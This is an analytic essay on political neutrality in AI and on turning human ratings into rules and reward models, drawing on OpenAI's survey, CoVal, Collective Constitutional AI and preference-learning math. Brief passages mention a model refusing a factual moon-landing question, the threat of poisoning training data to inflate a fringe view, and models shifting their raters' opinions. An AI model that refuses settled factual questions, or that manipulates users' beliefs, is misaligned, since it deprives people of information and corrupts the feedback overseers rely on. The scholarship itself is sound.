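The PARETO study assumed two sides per issue, which suits questions like whether to keep the electoral college. Other issues have more than two sides, and somebody has to decide which positions to include. Stray thinks a position should be included if many people hold it or if it affects many people, and that it may be practical to consider only three to five groups.

The size of a group therefore matters. Stray and colleagues mention a clustering method that guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. With four sides, a group needs at least a quarter of the population. In the study of viewpoint coverage, 5% of participants held the mixed position on gun control, so it would be guaranteed a place only if there were at least 20 sides.

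Counting a view's supporters instead of judging its arguments keeps the developer from excluding the view because it seems foolish, but also lets it in because it is popular. Stray is unsure whether a model should ever present the best case for a flat Earth. He suggests that it might do so for a user who believes the Earth is flat, in the hope that the user finds the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. He also warns that someone could manipulate a model by planting text in its training data that makes a fringe position look widespread.

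Equal approval also ignores differences in power. Critics of formal equality argue that treating a strong and a weak side equally preserves the strong side's advantage. Stray and colleagues give three replies: their rule already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and people often dispute which side has more power. The first reply applies only if the weaker side is also the smaller one. Stray and colleagues concede that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some situations, but don't specify which ones.

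### The choice of candidate answers

The rule can only select from answers that someone has written and tested. PARETO had eight answers per question, and only GPT wrote a balanced one. The success of GPT's balanced answers shows that the format works, but not that GPT would write them better than Claude or Gemini. It also doesn't show how close the answers came to the best possible one, because the true frontier is unknown.

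With few candidates, the rule can also behave strangely. Suppose a developer has tested answers A and B, then adds C:

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

Without C, the rule selects A. Both sides like C more than A, so adding C removes A from the frontier. B stays on the frontier because side 2 likes it slightly more than C, and the rule now selects B because its gap is smaller than C's. Adding a better answer has changed the developer's choice from A to B, which side 1 likes less than either A or C.

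Choosing the answer whose lower score is highest avoids this, because it selects C. In PARETO, the balanced answer won 12 issues whether the researchers used the gap, the ratio or the lower score, and the totals for the other answers shifted by at most one issue. A developer with few candidates should still calculate the lower score as well as the gap. If the two measures favour different answers, writing more candidates that fall between those answers would be sensible.

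### Whether neutrality is possible

Even a perfect set of candidates would not satisfy people who think no answer can be neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for this view in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. The middle ground between left and right is also a political position, and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. People with biases select the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer to a particular user.

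The paper doesn't conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Approach | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as their legal rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Users get frustrated, and even a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
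| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers can't suit individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
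| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Users may get confused, and some models may be unsafe |

Maximum equal approval is closest to reasonable pluralism, except that raters' approval determines how to present the views. The paper also shows how pluralism can go too far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the researchers wanted direct answers. They did want several viewpoints on contested political questions, and GPT-4o gave them in 99.3% of its answers. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and humans checked only a small sample.

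Stray argues that defining neutrality as never changing anyone's political opinions would make a model worse. If developers trained a model to leave voting intentions unchanged, it would learn to omit any fact that might give someone a good reason to change their vote.

The impossibility argument refutes the claim that a model can answer political questions without any values, but Stray doesn't make that claim. He bases equal approval on a moral commitment, the belief that people with opposing opinions deserve equal respect, and he and his colleagues accept that some AI models may openly take sides. Their rule provides a way to measure how neutral an answer is. By this measure, GPT's balanced answers, with an average gap of 0.01, are more neutral than its default answers, with an average gap of 0.12. The measure doesn't show whether people's acceptance is a good enough reason to give an answer.

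The argument about silence is harder to answer. Hall warns that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. If a voter asks whether to abolish the death penalty and a balanced answer leaves them undecided, the law is more likely to stay as it is. Both sides could approve of the answer without noticing this effect, so approval scores would not reveal it. To detect it, a developer would have to ask people their position on the issue before and after they read the answer.

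## Turning ratings into rules and training data

A developer that has found widely accepted answers on 20 issues still has to decide how its model should handle every other question. It can write general rules based on people's ratings or train the model on the ratings themselves. Both methods combine many people's judgements into a single rule or number, which can easily hide disagreement among them.

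### From a survey to the Model Spec

OpenAI took the first route in its August 2025 collective alignment project, the survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries mentioned at the start. About a third lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

The participants, who did not read the Model Spec itself, each looked at 5 to 20 prompts (requests from an imaginary user) where people could reasonably want different things from a model. Each prompt came with four answers. A model wrote three to represent different opinions about how best to reply, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers and gave their reasons.

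OpenAI then built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures how often people agree with the ranking model, which doesn't show how often they agree with each other. If it refers to choices between two answers, two people picked at random could agree with each other anywhere from 68% to 100% of the time. They agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if 80% of people side with the model on every pair of answers, and 100% of the time if everyone sides with the model on four pairs out of five and everyone opposes it on the fifth. The average also doesn't show whether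 the same people disagree with the model each time, as a group with different values would.

The ranker is also an imperfect stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the text leaves room for interpretation and that another model might rank the answers differently. The ranker had learned from human preference data in its earlier training, so some of the 80% may reflect people's preferences rather than what the Spec requires.

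### Which proposals OpenAI adopted

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In the first, a model studied the disagreements, suggested new wording for the Spec, and kept the suggestions that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher realised from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but no researcher could read every response in a much larger survey.

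The proposals then went through an internal review, where staff also considered safety policy, planned products and risks that ratings can't reveal. Summaries by the AI vendor OwnYourAI and the website LLMBase describe three of the outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | The existing rule was ambiguous |
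| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

The adopted change clarified a rule that already allowed general persuasive political content. The other two proposals would have changed what the model may do, and OpenAI adopted neither, although participants supported both.

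OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this caution. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees no harm in a single tailored message may still object to a campaign that sends out a million. They also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a model. But OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so it doesn't know whether the new wording is what they wanted.

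Before this project, pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already informed some changes to an earlier version of the Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI planned to include the newly adopted changes in the next release, and in March 2026 it still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in. The deferred proposal came back in October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Participants had favoured this direction, but Altman justified it on the principle of treating adults like adults, so his announcement is poor evidence that the survey caused the change.

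### Scoring answers by the public's criteria

The same survey supplied the criteria for CoVal, the dataset of rubrics that Hitzig and colleagues released in January 2026. Participants saw six criteria per prompt and could add their own, which nobody else rated. The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, including one that required an answer to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

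An answer's score depends on which criteria it meets. If *r̄* is a criterion's average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{met}} \bar r_k\, n_k^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Suppose 16 people give "cites evidence" an average rating of 6 and "takes one side" an average of −5. A single participant adds "explains where the idea came from" and rates it 8. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first two averages double to 12 and −10 points, while the third stays at 8. The best possible total is 12 + 8 = 20. An answer that only cites evidence scores 12/20, or 0.6. If it also takes one side, it scores 2/20, or 0.1.

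This rule can give one person's opinion a lot of weight. The lone participant's 8 points count as much as an average rating of 4 from 16 people. Averaging also hides disagreement. If eight people rate "takes one side" at 8 and another eight rate it at −8, the ratings average to zero and the criterion counts for nothing.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each person compared the crowd's original favourite with two rewritten versions, one that met more of the criteria and one meant to be clearer and more helpful in general. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged the rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt. The scores put two answers in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time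 with the full set of criteria and 76% with a shortened set.

The crowd's preference is easier to predict than an individual rater's because averaging removes the disagreement among raters. Suppose that in every comparison 72% of raters prefer the same answer, and a score identifies that answer 75% of the time. The score will then match only about 61% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28).

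The scores matched the crowd less well on the original answers, at 61% and 58%, even though the participants had written their criteria after reading those answers. Hitzig and colleagues say the two results are hard to compare because the sets of answers differed. It seems safest to treat the 75% as the method's accuracy on this kind of rewritten answer, not its general accuracy.

### How a short list hides a conflict

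The full set of criteria often contains conflicting demands. The shortened "core" version avoids these conflicts by keeping at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Language models did much of the selection, and people reviewed it.

One prompt asks for the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" (polygyny is the marriage of one man to several women). The following criteria all had positive average ratings:

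| Full list | Core list |
|---|---|
| Use a neutral, culturally respectful tone | Kept |
| Give supported economic advantages | Kept |
| Explain the economics with simple analogies | Kept |
| Assess how polygyny affects gender equality, including benefits and harms for women | Shortened to "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality" |
| Point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | No separate criterion |
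| Keep to the economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary unless asked | Gone |
| Include relevant Islamic context | Gone |

An answer cannot keep strictly to economics and also discuss religion and gender equality. The core list resolves this conflict by requiring a mention of gender equality, so an answer that does exactly what the user asked cannot get full marks. A developer who sees only the four remaining criteria would not know that participants had made conflicting requests.

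The validation test could hardly detect this loss, because the researchers compared the full and core versions with an average ranking, in which minority views count for little. The two versions' agreement on the order of about 90% of pairs is therefore only weak evidence that little of importance is missing. The researchers also published the full list, and recommend using it to find which criteria divide people and how the scores change for different subgroups. They warn that a model trained to maximise such scores may learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

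### Collective Constitutional AI

An earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), selected its rules by cross-group agreement instead of average ratings. It built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model compares answers according to written principles, and the model's choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. Through Polis, 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on principles, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training could not implement, such as a duty to report crimes, which left 275 statements.

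Polis divided the voters into two groups. The researchers ranked the statements by the Polis score and took the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted a document of similar length so that the usual training method would work. Matching that length happened to produce a demanding cut-off. The lowest score included was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group (0.85 × 0.85).

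About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
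|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues consider the two models equivalent on harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. For example, it explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

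These results show that a developer can train a working model on principles chosen by the public. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. Even if both groups accept a general principle, such as "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic", they might disagree about which response fits it, and an AI model makes that decision during training.

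### What happens to a 60–40 split

A developer can also skip the written rules and train a reward model on people's choices. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about gun control, and 60 prefer answer A while 40 prefer answer B. By the formula given at the start, the reward model should give A a reward 0.41 higher than B (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The split is still visible at this stage, because a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% preference for A.

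The next stage of training can almost erase it. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training finds the best balance between a high reward and staying close to the starting point, the odds become

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

| Penalty strength β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
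|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost never gives the answer that 40 people preferred. Real training rarely reaches this exact balance, but it pushes the model in the same direction. This is useful on a factual question if the majority is right, but on a contested value question it means that almost everyone gets the answer a narrow majority chose.

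With more than two answers, the majority's favourite may not win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proved that standard preference learning implicitly applies a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose the raters also consider answer C. The 60 raters in the larger group rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 in the smaller group rank them B, C, A. Across all pairwise comparisons, raters prefer B 140 times and A 120 times, so B wins the Borda count even though most raters rank A first.

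| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

If each pair of answers appears equally often, the best-fitting reward model ranks answer B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. It gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A when only 40% do. This happens because training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and B has the most wins.

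B may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But if C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, were removed from the data, A would win. A developer can therefore change which side's favourite answer the model learns to give by changing which other answers raters see, even if the developer doesn't mean to and no rater changes their mind.

### Keeping more of the disagreement

Comparisons also lack information about how much people like each answer. Suppose that everyone in a group gives the same approval score:

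| | Larger group (60 raters) | Smaller group (40 raters) | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

These scores fit the rankings above, but A now has the highest average, because the larger group likes it very much. The developer can account for the division between the groups in several ways.

One option is to predict the whole distribution of scores. The scores for A have a standard deviation of 0.34 and those for B have one of 0.05. A cautious developer could subtract the standard deviation from the average, which leaves 0.28 for A and 0.49 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule of this kind on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. It made their reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are requests designed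 to get around a model's safety training. But the method depends on predicting the spread well, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested still missed many of the pairs that divided people.

The developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group, so that members of the larger group get A and members of the smaller one get B. OpenAI mentions a related idea for the future, offering several defaults that reflect different perspectives. Separate reward models suit matters of taste, where people can pick the style they like. They are riskier on political questions, because the model has to either ask users where they stand or guess, and each side then mostly reads answers that suit it. Each reward model also has less data to learn from, which affects the smallest groups most.

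A third option is to keep one model and protect whichever group it serves worst. The lowest approval from any group is 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, so this rule selects B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) develops a version that infers the groups from people's choices, then trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. It reports gains for minority groups without a loss for the majority in tests on small models. However, the rule gives great power to a group that is hard to please. If a small group of raters gave 0.05 to A and B and 0.1 to C, the rule would select C, which the 60 raters in the larger group strongly dislike. The developer would need to set a minimum group size, as with maximum equal approval.

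### Requiring a match only where people agree

All these methods try to learn something from every rating. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires an AI judge to match human ratings only where the raters agree with each other. The researchers, most of whom work for Alibaba's map service Amap, wanted to measure how human-like a model sounds in conversation. They argue that if two listeners disagree about whether a reply sounds natural, neither is wrong.

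Three experts scored each reply as fatally flawed, poor or good. All three agreed on 364 of 712 replies (51.1%), which Lin and colleagues call the consensus zone. Where the experts disagreed, the judge only had to give a score that someone could reasonably give. The researchers prefer this to predicting the distribution of ratings, because that approach treats agreed and disputed cases alike and rules out sensible judgements that none of the raters happened to make.

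The judge works from a rubric that language models wrote and repeatedly revised. For each revision, the models scored 200 other replies on which all three experts had agreed, looked for the causes of any mismatch with the experts, and changed the rubric's wording. The researchers tested the judge on 355 comparisons between replies in the consensus zone, and it matched the experts' verdict, including ties, in 78% of them. The best of nine other methods reached 58%, and two ordinary reward models reached only 15% and 22%.

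The reward models did badly because they favoured long, informative replies, while the experts often wanted short ones. In one conversation, a user was cooking under time pressure, and the experts preferred a one-sentence reply. All nine other methods chose the longer alternative.

The 78% covers only the half of the replies on which the experts agreed. For the other half, Lin and colleagues discuss two examples but give no success rate. In one, the experts gave all three possible scores, so any score from the judge would have matched at least one of theirs. In the other, the experts rated a reply as acceptable or good, but the judge flagged it for giving a diagnosis and discouraging the user from seeing a doctor. That looks more like a danger the experts missed than a legitimate difference of opinion, so a disputed reply may still contain an error.

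Three raters can also all agree by chance. If the public is split 60 to 40 over whether an answer is acceptable, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). A developer who used this approach for political answers would need more raters, drawn from both sides, before treating an answer as agreed on. So far, GrowLoop is a method for evaluating models, and the researchers leave training on its scores to future work.

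### AI judges on questions without a consensus

Language models ranked the answers for OpenAI's survey, applied the principles in Collective Constitutional AI and scored the replies in GrowLoop. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that give balanced answers to contested questions stay balanced when they judge answers.

They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree or the answer is unknown. These included moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on human answers, they generally chose questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, took on several roles:

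- As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As pairwise judges, they compared two short texts that argued for opposite sides and could declare a tie.
- As pointwise judges, they scored each text separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- As debate judges, they read three rounds of argument between two models and picked a winner or declared a tie.

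The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves. As pairwise judges, all of them took sides much more often. Pointwise judging also made them less neutral on political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions, but more neutral on ambiguous language. Debate did little to restore neutrality, since a judge's decisions stayed much the same whichever models were debating. On questions for which Radharapu and colleagues knew the distribution of human answers, the more decisive judges were further from that distribution.

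Part of the drop may come from the change of task. A judge may prefer one of two texts because it seems better written, without supporting its position. The researchers noticed that pointwise judges responded more to reasoning and presentation than to the side a text took. But the judges also showed regular tendencies, such as favouring the option that saves more lives in moral dilemmas and answering "no" when scientific evidence was mixed. Newer models may behave differently.

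Neutrality also depended on whether the prompt mentioned a neutral option. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an open response without mentioning one, it often picked a side. A developer should therefore always let an AI judge declare a tie, although the judges in the experiment took sides even when they had that option.

An AI judge that always prefers the same answer harms training more than a divided group of human raters does. If 60 of 100 people choose A, the reward model settles at a gap of 0.41 between the two rewards. If an AI judge picks A every time, no finite gap fits the data, and training keeps pushing the rewards apart until the developer stops it. For contested questions, it is better to use human raters and keep the share who chose each answer, so that the data at least includes the 40 people who preferred B.

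## When agreement is a reason to give an answer

When a dataset preserves a 60–40 split among raters, the developer still has to decide what to do about it. That decision depends on why the raters' judgements should count, which depends on the role the developer has given them.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority.

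In the extension role, raters apply the developer's standard to cases the developer has no time to judge. They should choose as they think the developer would, and the developer may overrule them whenever it disagrees. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if an applicant's agreement with them was below 75%. High agreement in this role means the raters have understood the standard.

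In the evidence role, raters tell the developer about something independent of both of them. It may be a plain fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, and then agreement among people who know the subject supports the claim, within the limits of the jury theorem. It may also be a fact about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. If 45% of them do, 45% is the correct result, and low agreement doesn't mean anyone rated badly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is suited to measuring this second kind of fact because it told its 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric.

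In the authority role, raters' judgement binds the developer because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this kind of authority. A group can acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has consented to follow its decisions. The group then resembles a small legislature, and a vote of 55 to 45 settles a question as validly as one of 95 to 5, so kappa and alpha are not tests of quality in this role.

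By this standard, few of the projects described so far gave raters authority. OpenAI turned down some of the changes its survey participants wanted, so it treated their views as evidence. Collective Constitutional AI came closer, though its researchers decided which statements to remove and where to cut off the list.

Confusing the roles can make the public seem responsible for decisions it didn't make. A company might choose raters who agree with its staff, overrule the rest, and then announce that the public has decided how its model behaves. Unclear instructions cause a less obvious problem. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear whose idea of harm they should use. Coyne suggests that this kind of uncertainty may partly explain the low agreement in much of this research.

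Whether to treat agreement as evidence or as authority depends on what, if anything, settles the question. Where a fact or a community's attitude settles it, Coyne recommends treating agreement as evidence. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, the developer can either impose its own standard or hand over authority. Imposing a standard keeps responsibility clearly with the company and seems acceptable for matters of style. For political controversies, Coyne prefers handing over authority, even on whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The public may have a claim to decide whether a model discusses elections, but a vote can't change who won, and a developer should hesitate before letting a majority stop a model from stating an established fact.

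### The case for consensus

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even a developer certain that it knew the right view of abortion would not have enough reason to build that view into AI. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people hold different values. Building one moral doctrine into AI would impose it on everyone who rejects it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept while still disagreeing.

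The model for this is the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights have tended to promote welfare. Similarly, a libertarian might want chatbots to leave political verdicts to the user because she values independent thought, and a socialist might want the same because he distrusts the companies that make chatbots.

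An overlapping consensus is much harder to reach than a high approval score. Gabriel requires it to include people from different cultures, give concrete guidance, and still hold after people have seen its principles in practice. In 2020 he thought it might be premature to speak of such a consensus on AI. A survey in which Americans read one answer per issue can't establish one, since people may accept an answer today for reasons they will reject on a second reading.

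Stray and colleagues make a more practical case, drawn from research on conflict and mediation. They see neutrality as a way to keep the trust of both sides, and they would rather have one AI source that everyone trusts than several, each trusted by a different hostile group. They also note that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective, so trust doesn't always require neutrality. Their participants rated whether they trusted the model and would use it again, and these ratings closely followed their approval of the answer. But each participant gave the ratings after reading a single answer on an issue, and trust in a source builds or erodes over years.

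Democratic procedures add legitimacy. Gabriel points out that a vote can show both that good arguments exist for a principle and that people have actually endorsed it. He thinks technologies that make decisions on a national scale may need such endorsement.

### Can everyone be wrong?

Many societies once approved of slavery, and a model trained to satisfy their members would have defended it. People today are presumably making serious moral mistakes too, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

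The best answer is that a consensus can justify what a developer does even if it is morally wrong. A court may have good reason to act on the verdict of a fair trial even though fair trials sometimes convict the innocent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) likewise separate the rule for combining ratings from the standard that makes an outcome right. They treat ratings as information about what people care about, and think developers should choose the rule that best serves what people care about.

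How far people's acceptance justifies an answer depends on what the answer says. Acceptance is nearly enough when a model gives the arguments about abortion and leaves the verdict to the reader, but no amount of approval would justify a model saying that slavery is permissible. A developer can make mistakes easier to correct by recording the objections. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges may take up.

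### The missing and the outvoted

Raters may agree because the people who would object aren't among them. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The largest share came from private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them. Better recruitment can correct some of this, although it can't bring in animals or people who have not been born. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

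Defenders of consensus can fairly point out that if the developer's employees decide instead, they will usually leave out far more people than an imperfect panel would. That is a good reason to prefer the panel, but it doesn't justify calling the result the will of humanity when the raters were paid annotators from five countries.

A majority can also do wrong even when everyone is included. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, models trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They also imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, and suggest that the copyright holders might deserve a veto. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training methods that assume a single target and so suppress disagreement, whatever the raters intended.

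The traditional defence of majority rule is that the losers on one question win on others. If a rater has an independent 40% chance of being on the losing side of each vote, the chance of losing ten in a row is about one in 10,000. But a small group whose interests always differ from everyone else's may lose all ten, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

Requiring cross-group agreement protects such a group if somebody has recognised it as a group. But minorities also need other safeguards, because if one side objects to any answer that treats a despised minority as equals, a fair answer will score badly with that side and the requirement will favour a less fair one.

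### Quick ratings and vague principles

People who rate an answer in two minutes might judge it differently after a week's thought. Gabriel distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their choices from those they would have if they were rational and informed. A quick rating can have the same faults as other choices. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and those who have lived with hardship may ask for less than they deserve.

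The obvious remedy is to give raters more time, the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side. This preparation makes them less like ordinary users, so the developer has to decide what the ratings are for. Quick reactions are better evidence of how users will receive an answer, while considered judgements are a better basis for a rule that will govern millions of answers. Neither kind of rating rules out malice, because a fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. Whoever chooses the facts and arguments also gains some influence over the result.

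People may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. The review of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed over what these meant and how to apply them. Some people take fairness in AI to mean that a system doesn't discriminate, while others think it also concerns who gets rich from the technology. Brent Mittelstadt, whom Gabriel quotes, warns against celebrating principles "that hide deep political and normative disagreement".

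Raters face this problem with every difficult comparison. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify which should give way in a borderline case. It cites *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which found that the principle that took priority in practice varied between datasets and between annotators.

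Some vagueness is harmless, because people in an overlapping consensus can support the same rule for different reasons. It becomes a problem when they support different rules under the same name. A developer can check by asking members of opposing groups to apply the agreed principle separately to the same 20 answers. They share a rule if they give the same verdict on 19, but little more than its wording if they agree on only 11.

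### When models influence their judges

Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without anyone intending to persuade them. After a few years, many of the people who rate a model's answers will have formed some of their opinions by using it. Suppose 60% of people approve of an answer, and each year of use leads 5% of those who still disapprove to change their minds. After five years, approval reaches 69%, although the answer hasn't changed. The developer would see a growing consensus and might take it as confirmation of the answer.

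Newspapers, schools and friends shape opinions too, and people often change their minds because they have learned something. A developer that excluded everyone whose opinions had been influenced would have no raters left. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. They also warn that a system that optimises for people's current preferences may end up shifting them.

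Developers can at least look for the effect by keeping early ratings, having new raters judge the same answers, and comparing people who use the model daily with people who hardly use it. The last comparison is imperfect because people who avoid AI differ in other ways, and it becomes harder as fewer of them remain.

### Alternatives to a single agreed answer

One alternative is to set limits that no majority can override. Gabriel considers human rights a promising source of such limits because many traditions support them. Rights against being harmed are widely accepted but leave most questions open. There is less agreement on rights to goods such as healthcare, though they would give a model more guidance. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

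Limits can also come from imagining what people would choose behind what Rawls called the veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and suggests, more tentatively, that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. These are one philosopher's estimates of a hypothetical choice, and other philosophers may disagree.

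Limits of either kind shift some control from the public to whoever interprets them. A developer will sometimes need these limits anyway. Hitzig and colleagues warn that an answer that scores high on the public's criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

A developer could also offer several defaults or adapt answers to each user. Many users would like this, since Fisher and colleagues report that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. But this gives up the shared source that Stray and colleagues hope for. Disagreement would also remain within each group, because a model for Catholics or for trade unionists still has to answer questions on which Catholics or trade unionists disagree.

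Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and advise developers to stop expecting agreement. They reject the assumption that people would converge on one ethics if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability. In their view, societies stay together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which work even when people's values remain opposed. They make four proposals for AI:

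- Models should know more about the situation they are used in. A mildly offensive joke may suit an assistant for comedy writers and be out of place in technical support.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the models they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Models should keep adapting to feedback as norms change.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share the decisions, so that no single authority makes them all.

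They argue that a single model for every setting has to suit the strictest setting, which makes the model bland. Their proposals would give up a single shared answer, and someone would still have to decide when communities disagree, as in one of their examples, where a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A court can settle that case only if enough people accept its authority or have to obey it.

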